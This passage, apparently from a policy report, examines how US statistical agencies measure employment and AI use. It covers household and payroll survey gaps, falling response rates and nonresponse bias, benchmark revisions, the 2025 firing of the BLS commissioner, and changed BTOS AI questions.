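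Using a single factor means assuming that the mix was as wrong in 2020 as at the end of 2025. BLS acknowledges that it doesn't know the timing of the error, and it has not produced these series for separate demographic groups. But it does produce one for the household survey's employment count adjusted to the payroll survey's definition, so the two surveys can be compared across the January breaks. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) plots a series of this kind alongside other recession indicators.

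### Choosing the more convenient number

Publishing two numbers makes it easy for people to cite the one they like. In January 2026, BLS reported that payrolls had risen by 50,000 in December. In a post reproduced in *Analyzing the Jobs Report with online BLS tools and AI* (2026), the commentator Stephen Moore told followers to ignore headlines about a weak report because the household survey gave "the real story", including 200,000 more people in the workforce. Something similar could happen with AI statistics, with a software company quoting the worker survey and a sceptic quoting the firm survey.

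Dropping one survey would not stop this, because private organisations publish their own figures. The payroll processor ADP does so for jobs, and there are many more private surveys of AI than official ones. An agency can, however, make a bad choice easy to expose. Moore's 200,000 is a third of the monthly change in household employment required for statistical significance. The payroll gain of 50,000 was also well within its margin of error, so the headlines about a weak month rested on little evidence too.

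An agency that kept only one survey would also have to pick the more accurate one in advance. The household count was the one in error in the late 1990s, and the payroll count was too high for a while after March 2024. Bowler and Morisi advise against treating either survey as right and the other as wrong.

Still, an explanation doesn't help readers who don't see it. BLS introduced the new controls on 6 March 2026, before the experimental series were ready. The series were on its website by 10 April, but the misleading comparisons came after that. BLS would reach more readers by putting a payroll-concept figure, free of the January break, in the opening paragraphs of each jobs report than by publishing a separate page of documentation.

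### A bridge for AI surveys

The employment bridge works because the CPS asks the questions it needs, such as whether a person is self-employed and has a second job. An agency that wants to compare firm and worker surveys of AI would likewise have to settle the concept before it writes the questionnaires. If both sides asked about generative AI in the same two weeks, and the worker survey identified civil servants and self-employed people so that analysts could remove them, the rates should satisfy

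person rate = (*W* × *a*) + ((1 − *W*) × *b*)

where *W* is the employment-weighted rate, *a* is the share of workers at AI-using firms who use AI themselves, and *b* is the same share at all other firms. With the late-2025 figures of 32% for *W* and 41% for the person rate, and *a* again at 60%, *b* would have to be 32%. In other words, nearly a third of workers at firms that reported no AI would have been using it.

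That seems high, but neither survey can show whether it is wrong. A worker survey could estimate *a* and *b* by asking people whether their employer uses AI, and a firm survey could check the answers by asking what share of staff use it. An agency could then publish *W*, *a* and *b* with every release, as BLS does with its payroll-concept series, so that readers could trace a change in the gap to one of them.

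Errors in the population controls would matter less for AI statistics than for employment statistics. AI surveys mostly report shares, and these errors change a share only if they change the mix of people. They would affect an estimate of the number of Americans who use AI as much as they affect the employment count.

Without a benchmark for AI use, though, reconciling surveys would depend more on matching individual answers. Abraham and colleagues found that, for 14% of adults, the two sources disagreed even on whether the person had a job.

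A January 1977 supplement to the CPS is an American precedent for a matched survey. It collected information from workers and their employers, and Mellow and Sider used it in 1983 to study errors in reported wages, hours, industry, occupation and union membership. A similar supplement could ask workers whether they use AI in their jobs and ask their employers whether the firm uses it. Where the answers disagreed, interviewers could go back to both and find out why, which nobody could do with the national totals. The survey would still miss AI that neither the worker nor the employer knows about.

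## Falling response rates

Surveys depend on firms and people answering, and a shrinking share of them do. Even the CPS, whose interviewers visit or telephone the households in its sample, is losing respondents. *More than Missing Data*, an Atlanta Fed analysis by Miller and Pitts, shows that the CPS response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% in February 2020. The pandemic pushed it down to 64.9% that June. It recovered to 79% by September 2020, then fell by more than two percentage points a year, roughly double the pre-pandemic pace, and dropped below 70% in 2024.

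### The 2025 shutdown

The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the Census Bureau collected no CPS data for October. The November response rate was 64.0%, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. The average for the previous 12 months was 68.4%.

Part of the drop came from the way the survey rotates its sample. Each household gives interviews for four months, has eight months off, and returns for four more. The Bureau kept to this schedule, so households due to start in October had their first interview in November, along with the usual new group. First-time households therefore made up a quarter of the sample, twice the normal share. First interviews take longer and usually require a visit. Miller and Pitts add that the Bureau had not sent the letters that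 normally announce these visits.

By February 2026 the response rate was about 66%, three points below September's but back in line with the trend before the shutdown. The recovery came from households that had joined the survey before the shutdown, which responded more often than the trend predicted. Households that joined afterwards responded less often than predicted in 12 of 13 readings. The effect on the overall rate was only about one point in February, but the last of the older households leave the sample by January 2027, and the rate will fall if the newer ones don't respond more often.

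### Employers, Britain and the AI surveys

Employers answer surveys less often than households do. *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers both surveys behind the monthly jobs report. Between 2015 and 2025, the response rate fell from 87% to 69% for the household survey (CPS) and from 62% to 42% for the employer survey (CES). GAO also gives a figure of about 90% for CES responses received by the third release in 2024, which must have a different base, probably employers that already take part.

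Response rates have been even worse for the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which asks employers about vacancies and hiring. Its rate averaged 66% in 2012–14 and 34% in the six months after the shutdown, according to the investment manager NISA's *Hiring rebounds strongly in volatile JOLTS data*.

Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures in Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026) imply that responses to Britain's Labour Force Survey, the counterpart of the CPS, fell from about 84,100 in 2019 to a low of about 44,200 in 2023. Responses were back up to 77,927 in the last quarter of 2025. This recovery doesn't show that people have become more willing to answer, because a statistical office can get more responses by approaching more households. The ONS plans to introduce a replacement survey in 2027.

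| Survey | Who answers | Earlier response rate | Recent response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Households | 90% (2013) | About 66% (February 2026) |
| CES | Employers | 62% (2015) | 42% (2025) |
| JOLTS | Employers | 66% (2012–14) | 34% (after the 2025 shutdown) |
| Danish AI survey of firms | Firms | 23.1% (2023) | 18.9% (2024) |
| Danish AI survey of individuals | People aged 18–64 | 19.6% (2023) | About 19% (2024) |
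| BTOS | Firms | | About 10% (winter 2025–26) |
| Census household pulse survey | Households | | 10%, assumed in planning (2026) |

The two American AI surveys have response rates less than a sixth of the CPS's. If anything, this understates the gap between the BTOS and the CPS, because the BTOS counts a firm that answers a single question as a response, while the CPS counts only completed interviews. The Danish firm survey's response rate fell four percentage points in a year with no change to its sampling frame or design.

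### Why a low rate is not itself a bias

Nonresponse makes estimates less precise by reducing the number of answers, and it can leave a group of respondents who don't represent the population.

Statisticians can measure the first kind. In November 2025 the unemployment rate had to move by 0.26 percentage points to count as statistically significant, compared with 0.21 in September. Most of the increase came from the missing October data, and the record-low response rate alone raised the standard error by only 4%. But the losses add up over the years. The CPS samples 60,000 eligible households, as it did in 1981, but each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 two decades ago, according to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). At that ratio, fewer than 50 answers can shift the unemployment rate by a tenth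 of a percentage point.

The second kind is nonresponse bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who don't. Its size is

bias ≈ (1 − response rate) × (average among respondents − average among nonrespondents)

If respondents and nonrespondents are alike, a survey with a 20% response rate has no nonresponse bias, but a survey with an 80% response rate can be six points out if the two groups differ by 30 points. This is why the Bureau of Labor Statistics says on its page of response rates that they "don't relate well to nonresponse bias", citing Groves and Peytcheva's 2008 review of many studies.

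A single survey can be sound on one question and biased on another. GAO reviewed studies of the CPS that found little bias in the unemployment rate, although none of them covered years after 2021. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* describes a study that linked the CPS to tax data. It found no bias in the survey's income estimates before the pandemic, but found that they have been too high since 2020. The Census Bureau responded with adjusted weights.

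Brookings also mentions an estimate that bias may not appear until the response rate falls below 30%. No such threshold can hold for every survey question, because the response rate does not measure how respondents differ from nonrespondents. Every AI survey in the table has a response rate below 30%, so none would qualify even if that threshold were safe.

### How response could distort AI use

Suppose that 400 people in a sample of 1,000 use AI. If 25% of users and 17% of non-users respond, 100 users and 102 non-users reply, for an overall response rate of 20.2%. The survey's estimate of AI use is then 49.5%, but the true rate is 40%. Among the 798 people who did not reply, 300 are users, or 37.6%. The 9.5-point error is the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference in AI use between respondents and nonrespondents, or 0.798 × (49.5 − 37.6).

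An equivalent version of the formula is more useful for judging how much a low response rate matters:

bias = (share of users × share of non-users × gap between their response rates) ÷ overall response rate

Here that is (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.08) ÷ 0.202, again 9.5 points. If users responded at 75% and non-users at 67%, the gap would still be eight points, but the bias would be only 2.7 points. A low response rate creates no bias by itself, but it magnifies the effect of any difference in willingness to answer. A bigger sample doesn't reduce this bias. With 117,000 answers, the number the BTOS supplement collected, random sampling error would be only a fraction of a point, but the 9.5-point bias would remain.

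The direction of the gap is hard to guess. People who use a chatbot every day are probably comfortable with online forms and may be curious about a survey on AI, while firms that don't use AI may decide the survey doesn't apply to them. But employees who use a chatbot without permission may not want to tell a government office, and people who avoid AI because they fear for their jobs may be eager to say so. If non-users in the example responded at 25% and users at 17%, the survey's estimate would be 31% instead of 49.5%.

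Interest in the subject probably affects who responds to the BTOS less than it did in the Danish surveys, because most BTOS questions are about revenue, hiring and demand, while the Danish surveys were entirely about AI or digital technology. An agency could measure the effect by describing its survey as about AI in half of the invitations and as about business conditions or working life in the other half. If the two halves reported different rates of AI use, interest in the topic would be the likely reason.

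### What weighting can correct

Weighting can remove the part of nonresponse bias that comes from characteristics the agency already knows, such as education. Suppose half the sample are graduates, 60% of whom use AI, and half are non-graduates, 20% of whom do, so 40% of the whole sample use AI. If 25% of graduates and 15% of non-graduates respond, and AI use doesn't affect response within either group, the unweighted estimate is 45%. Weighting the responses so that each group counts for half brings the estimate back to 40%.

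Now suppose that users respond at 25% and non-users at 17% in both halves. The survey finds that 68.8% of graduates and 26.9% of non-graduates use AI, and weighting the halves equally gives 47.8%. Weighting removes less than two of the 9.5 points of error, because most of the difference in response is between users and non-users with the same education.

Weighting can correct much of the bias from nonresponse, but not all of it, even with Denmark's unusually good records. Pulito and colleagues used registers to estimate each firm's chance of responding, then gave more weight to the kinds of firms that rarely did. The average responding firm had 90 employees, compared with 36 in the whole population. Weighting cut the average to 38 and brought average revenue, which had been nearly three times too high, to within about 8% of the population's. Sales and service staff made up 11% of workers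 at responding firms and 17% in the population, but weighting raised their share only to 13%.

The weights also lowered respondents' average score on an index of digital technology use from 12.5 to 11.7 out of 18, which suggests that less digital firms were less likely to respond. But the index and AI use are both measured by the survey itself, and no register records them for firms that didn't respond, so there is no way to tell whether the weights correct either estimate enough.

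The White House budget office tells agencies to plan a study of nonresponse bias when they expect a response rate below 80%. For its survey of payroll jobs, BLS can compare responding employers with the full sample in tax records, but it has not published the results because of problems matching the two. It has commissioned an outside study that it expects to receive in 2026, according to GAO, but in June it was still unclear how much of the study BLS would publish. An equivalent study of the BTOS could compare respondents and nonrespondents by payroll, age and growth, but comparing their use of AI would require another method.

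### Remedies and the evidence for them

The largest American effort is the plan to let CPS households answer online. A first field test in 2025 covered 16,000 households, half new to the survey and half that had recently finished it. The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026) describes a second test and a goal of phasing in the changes during 2027 and 2028. Neither test was large enough to show whether people answer differently online, so BLS and the Census Bureau propose a parallel survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months. The whole modernization plan would cost about $60 million a year, compared with the roughly $110 million a year the Census Bureau spends collecting the regular CPS.

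The comparison is expensive, but without it nobody could explain a break in the series. If unemployment rose in the month the online form arrived, users could not tell whether the economy or the form was responsible. For the same reason, BLS ran an 18-month parallel survey of 12,000 households before the 1994 redesign. It reports that Britain, Germany and Canada have also learned the value of parallel surveys. Agency officials told GAO that tight funding, staff cuts and the shutdown had already slowed the work.

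Seven of the experts GAO interviewed expected an online option to raise response rates or cut costs, but there is little direct evidence yet of higher response. The BTOS and the Census household pulse survey already rely mainly on online forms and have response rates of about 10%, so going online may help only where interviewers still follow up with people who ignore the form. An online option could also skew AI statistics. One expert told GAO that people who answer online would tend to be younger and more familiar with technology, which is the group most likely to use AI.

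An online form also removes the interviewer, who can explain a confusing question. *Cognitive Testing for an Internet Self-Response Mode of the Current Population Survey* (2025) gives this as the reason for testing a prototype form in two rounds of interviews. Some CPS questions are so complex that respondents need careful probing to answer fully. Respondents would need similar help to decide whether a spelling checker counts as AI.

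GAO cites research showing that payments raise participation, and the payments could partly pay for themselves by reducing repeat visits. According to the Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey (CPS) 2026 Field Test*, the test offers gift cards of $15 or $25 to households that answer online by a deadline. The Bureau will vary the amount between households, which should show how much each extra dollar raises response. Even if response rates rise, gift cards could increase the bias in a question about AI if they mainly attract people who already like filling in online forms.

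Census officials told GAO that mandatory surveys get higher response rates, but BLS sees no noticeable difference in CES response rates between states that require employers to answer and states that don't. Officials suspect that the states with the requirement don't enforce it. A federal requirement would need an act of Congress, and BLS thinks the resentment it could cause would outweigh the gain. Compulsory AI questions might also get careless answers, since a manager who doesn't know which AI tools staff use could tick "no" to finish the form.

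Brookings suggests using administrative records to fill in background details such as age, which would shorten the questionnaire. Census researchers are also using them to predict which households will respond to a visit, a call or a letter. The records don't cover AI use, and BLS and Census officials think they arrive too late, and contain too many errors and differences in definition, to go directly into the monthly job figures.

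### Answers written by machines

Low response rates make cheap online panels more attractive, but panel members who are paid per questionnaire can have an AI system fill in dozens of them with plausible, consistent answers. This would raise the apparent response rate while making the data worse. Surveys about AI are especially vulnerable because the people most likely to cheat this way are AI users, and the answers their software gives might describe almost any kind of worker.

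Sampling from a list limits fraud because each invitation to a chosen address or business yields at most one questionnaire, so a fraudster can't sign up for more. The recipient could still ask a chatbot to complete the form. This is a particular worry for business surveys, where an employee may regard the form as a chore. An agency could estimate how common this is by calling back a random sample of respondents and repeating a few factual questions.

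### What pairing adds and what it costs

Having two surveys helps when one of them fails. BLS has no household data for October 2025 because it did not go back to ask people about the missed week. But employers keep payroll records, so BLS collected October's job count late and published it with November's. A firm survey and a person survey of AI use would also lose responses for different reasons, such as busy accounts departments at firms and ignored letters at households.

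But both surveys in a pair can become less reliable at the same time. Response rates for the CPS and the CES fell by 18 and 20 points over the same decade, and both dropped sharply after the pandemic began. If keen AI users were more likely to respond to both AI surveys, both estimates of AI use would be too high, and the gap between them might still look reasonable. Comparing the two surveys can therefore reveal a bias that affects one more than the other, but not a bias they share.

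Pairing the surveys is more useful if the agency knows who works where. Some workers who answer the person survey will have employers that ignored the firm survey. The agency could compare what they say about AI at their workplaces with what workers at responding firms say, and so estimate the unknown term in the formula, the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. Denmark has the registers to attempt this with its existing surveys. Workers' answers are an imperfect guide to their firms, as the large share who answered "don't know" shows, but the same imperfection would apply to both groups.

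The extra burden depends on the survey design. Two independent samples double the number of people the agency contacts, but each respondent completes one form. Matched surveys are harder because both the worker and the employer have to answer. If 20% of workers and 20% of employers reply, and their decisions are unrelated, 4% of the pairs will be complete. To get 5,000 complete pairs, an agency would have to contact 125,000.

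Agencies also worry that adding AI questions to an existing survey will drive people away. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) officials told GAO that they would have to cut other questions from the CPS to make room for new ones on informal work. The worry is reasonable, and Brookings lists survey length among the likely causes of nonresponse, but it offers no experiment showing that a few more questions lower the response rate. The longer first and fifth CPS interviews do have lower response rates, but BLS's *CPS Response Rates* attributes this mainly to the difficulty of reaching people in person for the first time or after a long break.

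The Census Bureau could test directly whether the BTOS's AI supplement discourages firms from responding. It could give the supplement to a random half of one panel and the ordinary form to the other half, then compare how many firms in each half reply to the next form 12 weeks later. It would also need to compare how many firms stop partway through, because a firm that answers a single question counts as a respondent, so firms that quit midway don't lower the official response rate.

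## Revisions, benchmarks and changed questions

Some employers answer the payroll survey late, and BLS changes its published job counts as those answers come in. In August 2023, BLS reported that US employers had added 187,000 jobs in July. It has since published four other figures for the same month, which GAO lists in its audit of the jobs report.

| Published | Jobs added in July 2023 | What changed |
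|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 187,000 | First estimate |
| September 2023 | 157,000 | Late answers and new seasonal factors |
| October 2023 | 236,000 | More late answers and new seasonal factors |
| February 2024 | 184,000 | New forecast for opening and closing firms, new seasonal factors |
| February 2025 | 148,000 | Tax count for March 2024, new seasonal factors |

### From first estimate to benchmark

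BLS begins collecting answers on the first business day after the 12th and stops on the Monday before the jobs report. In 2024, about 60% of participating employers replied in time for the first estimate, and about 90% by the third estimate.

BLS estimates employment in each industry by calculating the growth rate at workplaces that answered in both the current and the previous month, then applying that rate to the previous month's total. Suppose workplaces with 1 million jobs report on time and have grown by 0.2%, while workplaces with 500,000 jobs report late and have shrunk by 0.2%. Combined growth is 0.067%. In an industry of 10 million jobs, the late reports cut the estimated gain from 20,000 jobs to about 6,700.

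Seasonal factors remove swings that recur every year, such as summer jobs and holiday hiring. BLS re-estimates them each month using the newest data, so July's figure can change even if no employer changes its answer. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, found that new seasonal factors accounted for about two-thirds of the average monthly revision in 2021–24, but less than a tenth in 2025, when late answers accounted for most of it.

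BLS can't rely on the survey alone to count jobs at new and closed firms. A new business can't enter the sample until at least a year after it hires its first employee, and a closed one looks like any other business that doesn't reply. BLS assumes that jobs at new firms roughly replace those at closed ones, then adds a forecast of the remaining difference based on about five years of tax records. In 2025 this forecast accounted for more than 70% of the private job growth in the monthly reports. Since February 2026 it has also used the current month's survey answers.

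The annual benchmark then replaces the March estimate. About 97% of the benchmark count comes from unemployment insurance filings and the rest from sources such as railroad retirement records. BLS assumes that the error in the old March estimate built up steadily since the previous benchmark, so it adjusts each month's growth by a twelfth of the total (BLS, 2025). The March 2024 estimate was 598,000 jobs too high, or about 50,000 a month. Estimated growth for July 2023 was revised down by only 36,000, presumably because new seasonal factors offset part of the correction.

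The benchmark therefore corrected July 2023 without any new information about that month. Decker points out that the monthly ups and downs from the survey and the forecast stay in the data permanently. The benchmark shows how far off the year's total was, but not which months were wrong.

### How large revisions are

Between 2020 and 2025, the first and third estimates of private employment differed by an average of 0.065%, or roughly 85,000 of about 135 million jobs. That is more than the average monthly growth in total payrolls in the year before November 2026, which was 67,000 according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026). BLS first estimated a gain of 29,000 jobs for September 2026, raised it to 60,000 in November (*Employment Situation Summary*, 2026), and cut it to 3,000 in December.

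Benchmark revisions have averaged about 0.2% of employment over the past ten years. The one for March 2025 was much larger. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025), released that September, put it at −911,000 jobs, or −0.6%. The final figure in BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) was −862,000, or −0.5%. (The cut of 898,000 reported with the January 2026 jobs figures is the same correction after seasonal adjustment.)

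BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) puts the revision for March 2026 at −79,000 jobs, or −0.1%, which is again small. The final figure is due in February 2027. The total is small because larger errors in individual industries offset each other. BLS had counted about 155,000 too many jobs in retail and 135,000 too few in transport and warehousing. It had also missed 87,000 jobs, or 3%, in the information sector, where firms use AI the most. Anyone looking for AI job losses in that sector's monthly figures would have started from a count that was too low.

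GAO checked these revisions against BLS's own goals. Monthly revisions should stay within 0.1 percentage points of the first estimate in at least 10 months out of 12, and benchmark revisions should average less than 0.4% over five years. BLS met both goals from fiscal year 2020 to 2025, although it lowered the monthly target to 8 months out of 12 during the pandemic.

The goals are fairly easy to meet. A tenth of a percentage point is about 160,000 jobs, more than twice the recent average monthly gain. The benchmark revisions for 2021 to 2025 average about 0.3%, so BLS would meet the goal for them even with the largest revision since 2009 included.

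Twelve of the 14 experts GAO interviewed, who included former commissioners and people at banks and business associations, considered the report accurate enough for economic decisions, and the other two were neutral. But most of the 14 called large revisions a challenge, and one had started using three-month averages and private data to cope with them. GAO chose the experts for their range of perspectives, so their answers can't be generalized to all users.

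GAO also recommended that BLS publish what it knows about nonresponse and plan how to replace the outside advice it has lost. The government abolished three advisory committees in 2025, including one whose members had discussed changes to the forecast for new and closed firms.

### Whether lower response is to blame

The evidence conflicts, partly because researchers have compared different periods. The San Francisco Fed's *Do Low Survey Response Rates Threaten Data Dependence?* (2025) found that revisions between the first and second estimates since 2022 were about as large as the 1990–2019 average, even though response rates had fallen. Decker compared the first and third estimates and found that average revisions in 2020–25 were more than double those of 2015–19. Both findings can be right, because revisions were unusually small in 2015–19. Revisions in 2020–25 were about the same size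 as in 2007–09.

*Maintaining Reliability of America's Data Collection Methods* (2025), from Congress's Joint Economic Committee, attributes much of the recent change to late answers. It argues that when fewer employers reply in time for the first estimate, BLS has to fill in more missing answers, which leaves more to correct later. The mechanism is sound and fits what Decker found for 2025. But the committee relied mainly on the two trends moving together, and it allows that changes in the economy since the pandemic may also have made the missing answers harder to predict.

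Benchmarks are a better test of whether the survey itself has become less accurate, because even the third estimate can be wrong. Decker separated the error in the forecast for new and closed firms from all other errors. The forecast accounted for an average of 82% of the total in the large benchmark revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012, but 34% in those of 2022, 2024 and 2025, and 14% in 2025 alone. Most of the recent error must therefore come from the survey. Nonresponse is one possible cause, but some employers also report a different number to the survey than on their tax filing, which a higher response rate wouldn't fix.

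The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) reports no lasting change in the pattern of benchmark revisions between 1965 and 2025. It puts the March 2025 revision at −0.54%, just outside BLS's normal range of ±0.5%. However, tests of this kind mainly detect a shift in the average revision and could miss upward and downward revisions that had both grown larger.

The preliminary revision for March 2026 was small even though the response rate was only 42% in the middle of the period it covers, which also counts against a simple link between low response and large revisions. This is one year's figure, though, and BLS had improved its forecast by then. Lower response may well have made the payroll count less accurate, but nobody has shown by how much.

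### The dismissal of the commissioner

On 1 August 2025 BLS reported a gain of 73,000 jobs for July and made unusually large downward revisions to the two previous months. It cut May's gain from 144,000 to 19,000 and June's from 147,000 to 14,000, according to Calculated Risk's *July Employment Report* (2025). President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, alleging without evidence that the figures were rigged to make him look bad.

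The commissioner was in no position to rig the estimates. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) explains that the commissioner has no role in producing them and sees them only shortly before release. William Beach, who ran BLS in Trump's first term, called the commissioner's firing "baseless" and "damaging", according to PolitiFact.

The size of the June revision wasn't suspicious either. The San Francisco Fed's *Update on Payroll Employment Gains Data Revisions* (2025) compared it with every first revision since 1964 and found that about one in 14 was at least as large, or nearly one a year. Calculated Risk's *August Employment Report* (2025) shows that the next jobs report, which BLS published without McEntarfer, revised June down again, to a loss of 13,000 jobs.

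A week after the firing, Wall Street and economists still trusted the jobs figures, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump says he doesn’t trust the jobs data* (2025). The Senate confirmed a successor, the BLS economist Brett Matsumoto, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. In *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, Mutikani (2026) wrote that the appointment could ease concerns about trust. The small preliminary benchmark later that month attracted little attention, as the title of American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026) suggests.

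None of this measures trust among the general public, who may remember the accusation better than the rebuttal. The firing also gives future commissioners a personal reason to fear a large downward revision. Even a commissioner who resists that pressure may have trouble persuading sceptics that a favourable figure is honest.

### Error or honest updating

Most revisions are evidence both of a mistake and of an agency correcting itself. BLS treats the benchmark revision as a rough measure of the survey's total error. But it could have avoided most revisions only by publishing later. An estimate of July 2023's job growth that used benchmarks from both before and after that month was not available until February 2025, 18 months after the first estimate.

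One way to separate the two is to ask whether the revision was predictable. If a first estimate uses all the available information, later revisions should go up about as often as down, and past revisions shouldn't help forecast new ones. The Cleveland Fed found that past benchmark revisions do help, though less than they used to, and Decker found that monthly revisions in recent years were mostly downward. So some of the error was avoidable, and using current survey answers in the forecast for new and closed firms was a reasonable response.

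A figure that is never revised isn't necessarily more accurate than one that is. The unemployment rate has no benchmark because no administrative record shows who is looking for work, and Decker notes that its lack of benchmark revisions is not an advantage. The BTOS also has no outside count to check against, and it doesn't accept late answers, so its AI use rate can look steadier than the payroll figures while containing a larger error.

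### Candidates for an AI benchmark

No register counts AI use, so an agency would have to find a substitute that is nearly complete, is independent of the survey, and measures the same thing.

AI companies' usage logs are nearly complete for each company's own products, so an agency could use them to benchmark the volume of use and its monthly growth. They are unsuitable for benchmarking the share of workers or firms using AI, because one worker may use three chatbots, several may share an account, and some may use personal accounts for work. The logs would be most useful for alerting the agency to possible problems, such as when they show workplace use doubling while survey estimates stay flat.

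Software spending could serve as a benchmark for the share of firms that pay for AI. The existing card-payment data cover one company's customers, but an agency could survey AI sellers, who are far fewer than buyers, and add up their sales to businesses. The total would leave out free tools. It would also be hard to define, since many office programs now include an AI assistant in the price and neither buyer nor seller can say how much of the bill is for AI.

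A question in the economic census is the closest match. The Census Bureau conducts this count of US businesses every five years, and the law requires firms to answer. An AI question would give firm-weighted and employment-weighted rates for each industry, with little sampling error and much less nonresponse than the BTOS has. But the answers would still depend on what managers know, so even a compulsory form would miss chatbot use they are unaware of. BLS assumes that error builds up steadily over twelve months, and that assumption is harder to justify over five years.

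None of these would provide a benchmark for the person rate. A CPS supplement could provide a partial one, because a much larger share of households answer the CPS than the Census household pulse survey. The agency could adjust the pulse survey, which is quicker and cheaper, to match the supplement each time the supplement ran.

BLS also has a method for payroll items that lack their own benchmark. To estimate the number of women on payrolls, for example, it multiplies the benchmarked total by the survey's ratio of women to all employees. The Census Bureau could likewise apply AI rates for each industry and size class to the employment counts in tax records. This would correct the mix of firms behind the employment-weighted rate, but not errors in what firms say about AI.

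### Reading a new question as growth

A benchmark can't make a series comparable over time if its question has changed, because the figures before and after measure different things. The BTOS rate of AI use was about 10% in September 2025 and 18% in December, after the Census Bureau broadened the question. Treating the difference as growth would imply a rise of eight points in three months, a pace that would bring the rate to 47% by November 2026.

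Under the broader question, the share of firms using AI rose seven points in eleven months to 25.0%, or about 1.9 points every three months. If growth was similar in the autumn of 2025, only about two points of the eight-point rise when the question changed were growth, and the other six came from the new wording. Firms' use of AI would then have grown by about 12% in those three months, not 80%.

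This calculation works only because a year of later data is available, and it assumes steady growth. A split sample would have answered the question at the time. The Bureau could have sent the old wording to a random half of the firms in one round and the new wording to the other half. With about 10,000 answers to each, and rates of 10% and 17.3%, the ratio would be

17.3 ÷ 10 = 1.73

with a 90% margin of about 0.11 either way, or somewhat more after allowing for the weights. Running the test for 12 weeks, so that it covered all six panels, would cut the margin to about 0.04.

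Multiplying old figures by the ratio of new to old results puts them on the new basis, so the 3.7% of September 2023 becomes 6.4%. But a single ratio can be badly wrong for parts of the economy. It would have given 9% for manufacturing and 40% for professional services, where the new question gave 12% and 33%. The Bureau would do better to estimate a ratio for each sector and add up the results. It would also need to repeat the test periodically, because the ratio will drift if AI spreads faster in offices than in production.

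BLS can sometimes do better by rebuilding the old series from its original records. In its March 2024 benchmark, it moved about 50,000 jobs from computer manufacturing to corporate offices and recalculated the affected series back to January 2005. It could do this because it still knew which workplaces the jobs belonged to. The Census Bureau can't do the same for AI because it doesn't know, for example, whether a furniture maker that truthfully answered no in 2024 was using AI in its marketing.

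Whichever method an agency uses, it should publish the old series as collected, the new series, and a linked series labeled as an estimate, along with the ratio and its margin of error. Charts should show a gap between the old and new series, and data files should give them different names, because a footnote about the break is lost when someone copies the numbers into a spreadsheet.

### New question or old

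The Census Bureau was right to change its question, because the old wording missed much of the office work that firms use AI for. As that work grew, the old series would have captured a shrinking part of the subject and become steadily more misleading. Keeping the wording would have preserved comparability with two years of figures from the period when generative AI was spreading through businesses, and a trend is often more useful than a level.

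Switching the whole survey at once was less wise. Running both wordings for 12 weeks would have required no extra forms and made each rate only a little less precise during that time. The Bureau could still send the old wording to, say, a tenth of firms in every round, which would continue the old series at low precision and show whether the ratio between the two rates was drifting. A simpler option is to ask firms that say yes whether they used any AI in producing goods or services. But people may answer a follow-up differently from a standalone question, so that would need a split test too.

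The change of name from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" in October 2026 was harder to handle this way, because the executive order behind it probably ruled out using the old term for half the sample. The order does not bind university researchers or private pollsters, who could still split a sample of firms randomly in half and use one term with each half.

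## Measuring AI's effects on jobs from both sides

In the BTOS supplement of winter 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% said AI had not changed it. In the supplement two years earlier, according to Tabarrok, the shares were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. The answers varied little with firm size. Information was the only sector in which fewer than 92% of firms reported no change.

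These percentages are almost certainly shares of the firms that use AI. The question was about the effect of a business's own AI use, so non-users would have had nothing to report, and Tabarrok describes the results as answers from firms using AI. With 18% of firms using AI, 2.0% of users is about one in 280 of all firms. In the earlier supplement, when about 5% of firms used AI, 2.6% of users was about one in 770.

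So the share of all firms reporting a cut nearly tripled, while the share of AI users reporting one fell. The November 2025 question was broader and counted many light users for the first time, which probably explains part of both changes. A firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements has less reason to change its staffing than one that has reorganised its production around AI.

### Counting firms and counting jobs

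The share of firms that add or cut jobs because of AI is a poor guide to how many jobs are gained or lost. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI, and 23 of them add two workers each because of it, for a gain of 46 jobs. Another 20 firms cut jobs because of it. Nineteen of them cut two jobs each, and the last, which has 10,000 employees, cuts 3% of its staff, or 300 jobs. The 1,000 firms lose 292 jobs overall, even though more of them added jobs than cut them.

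Tabarrok found that weighting the answers by employment gives essentially the same result, which means large employers don't answer very differently from small ones. But the weights ignore the size of each cut, so an employer of 10,000 that cuts three jobs counts as much as one that cuts 3,000.

In the supplement, 10% of firms using AI reported that it had performed a task an employee used to do, about five times the share that reported a job cut. So at least four in five of the firms in that 10% kept or raised their headcount. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks, however, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years.

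Bonney and colleagues also compared firms with one another, and the results were more worrying than managers' direct answers. Firms that had deployed AI in more of their functions, or invested in it operationally, tended to have falling employment. Employees' use of AI for their own tasks was not linked to falling employment after the analysis controlled for deployment and investment. Deployment may have caused the falls, or firms already under pressure to save money may both shrink and buy AI. The supplement can't separate the two explanations.

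### What executives and employees expect

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries about the size and direction of AI's effect on their number of employees. The executives chose among five answers, ranging from an increase of more than 5% to a cut of more than 5%. More than 90% reported no effect over the past three years, and the average effect was about zero. In the United States, the average was a cut of 0.09%.

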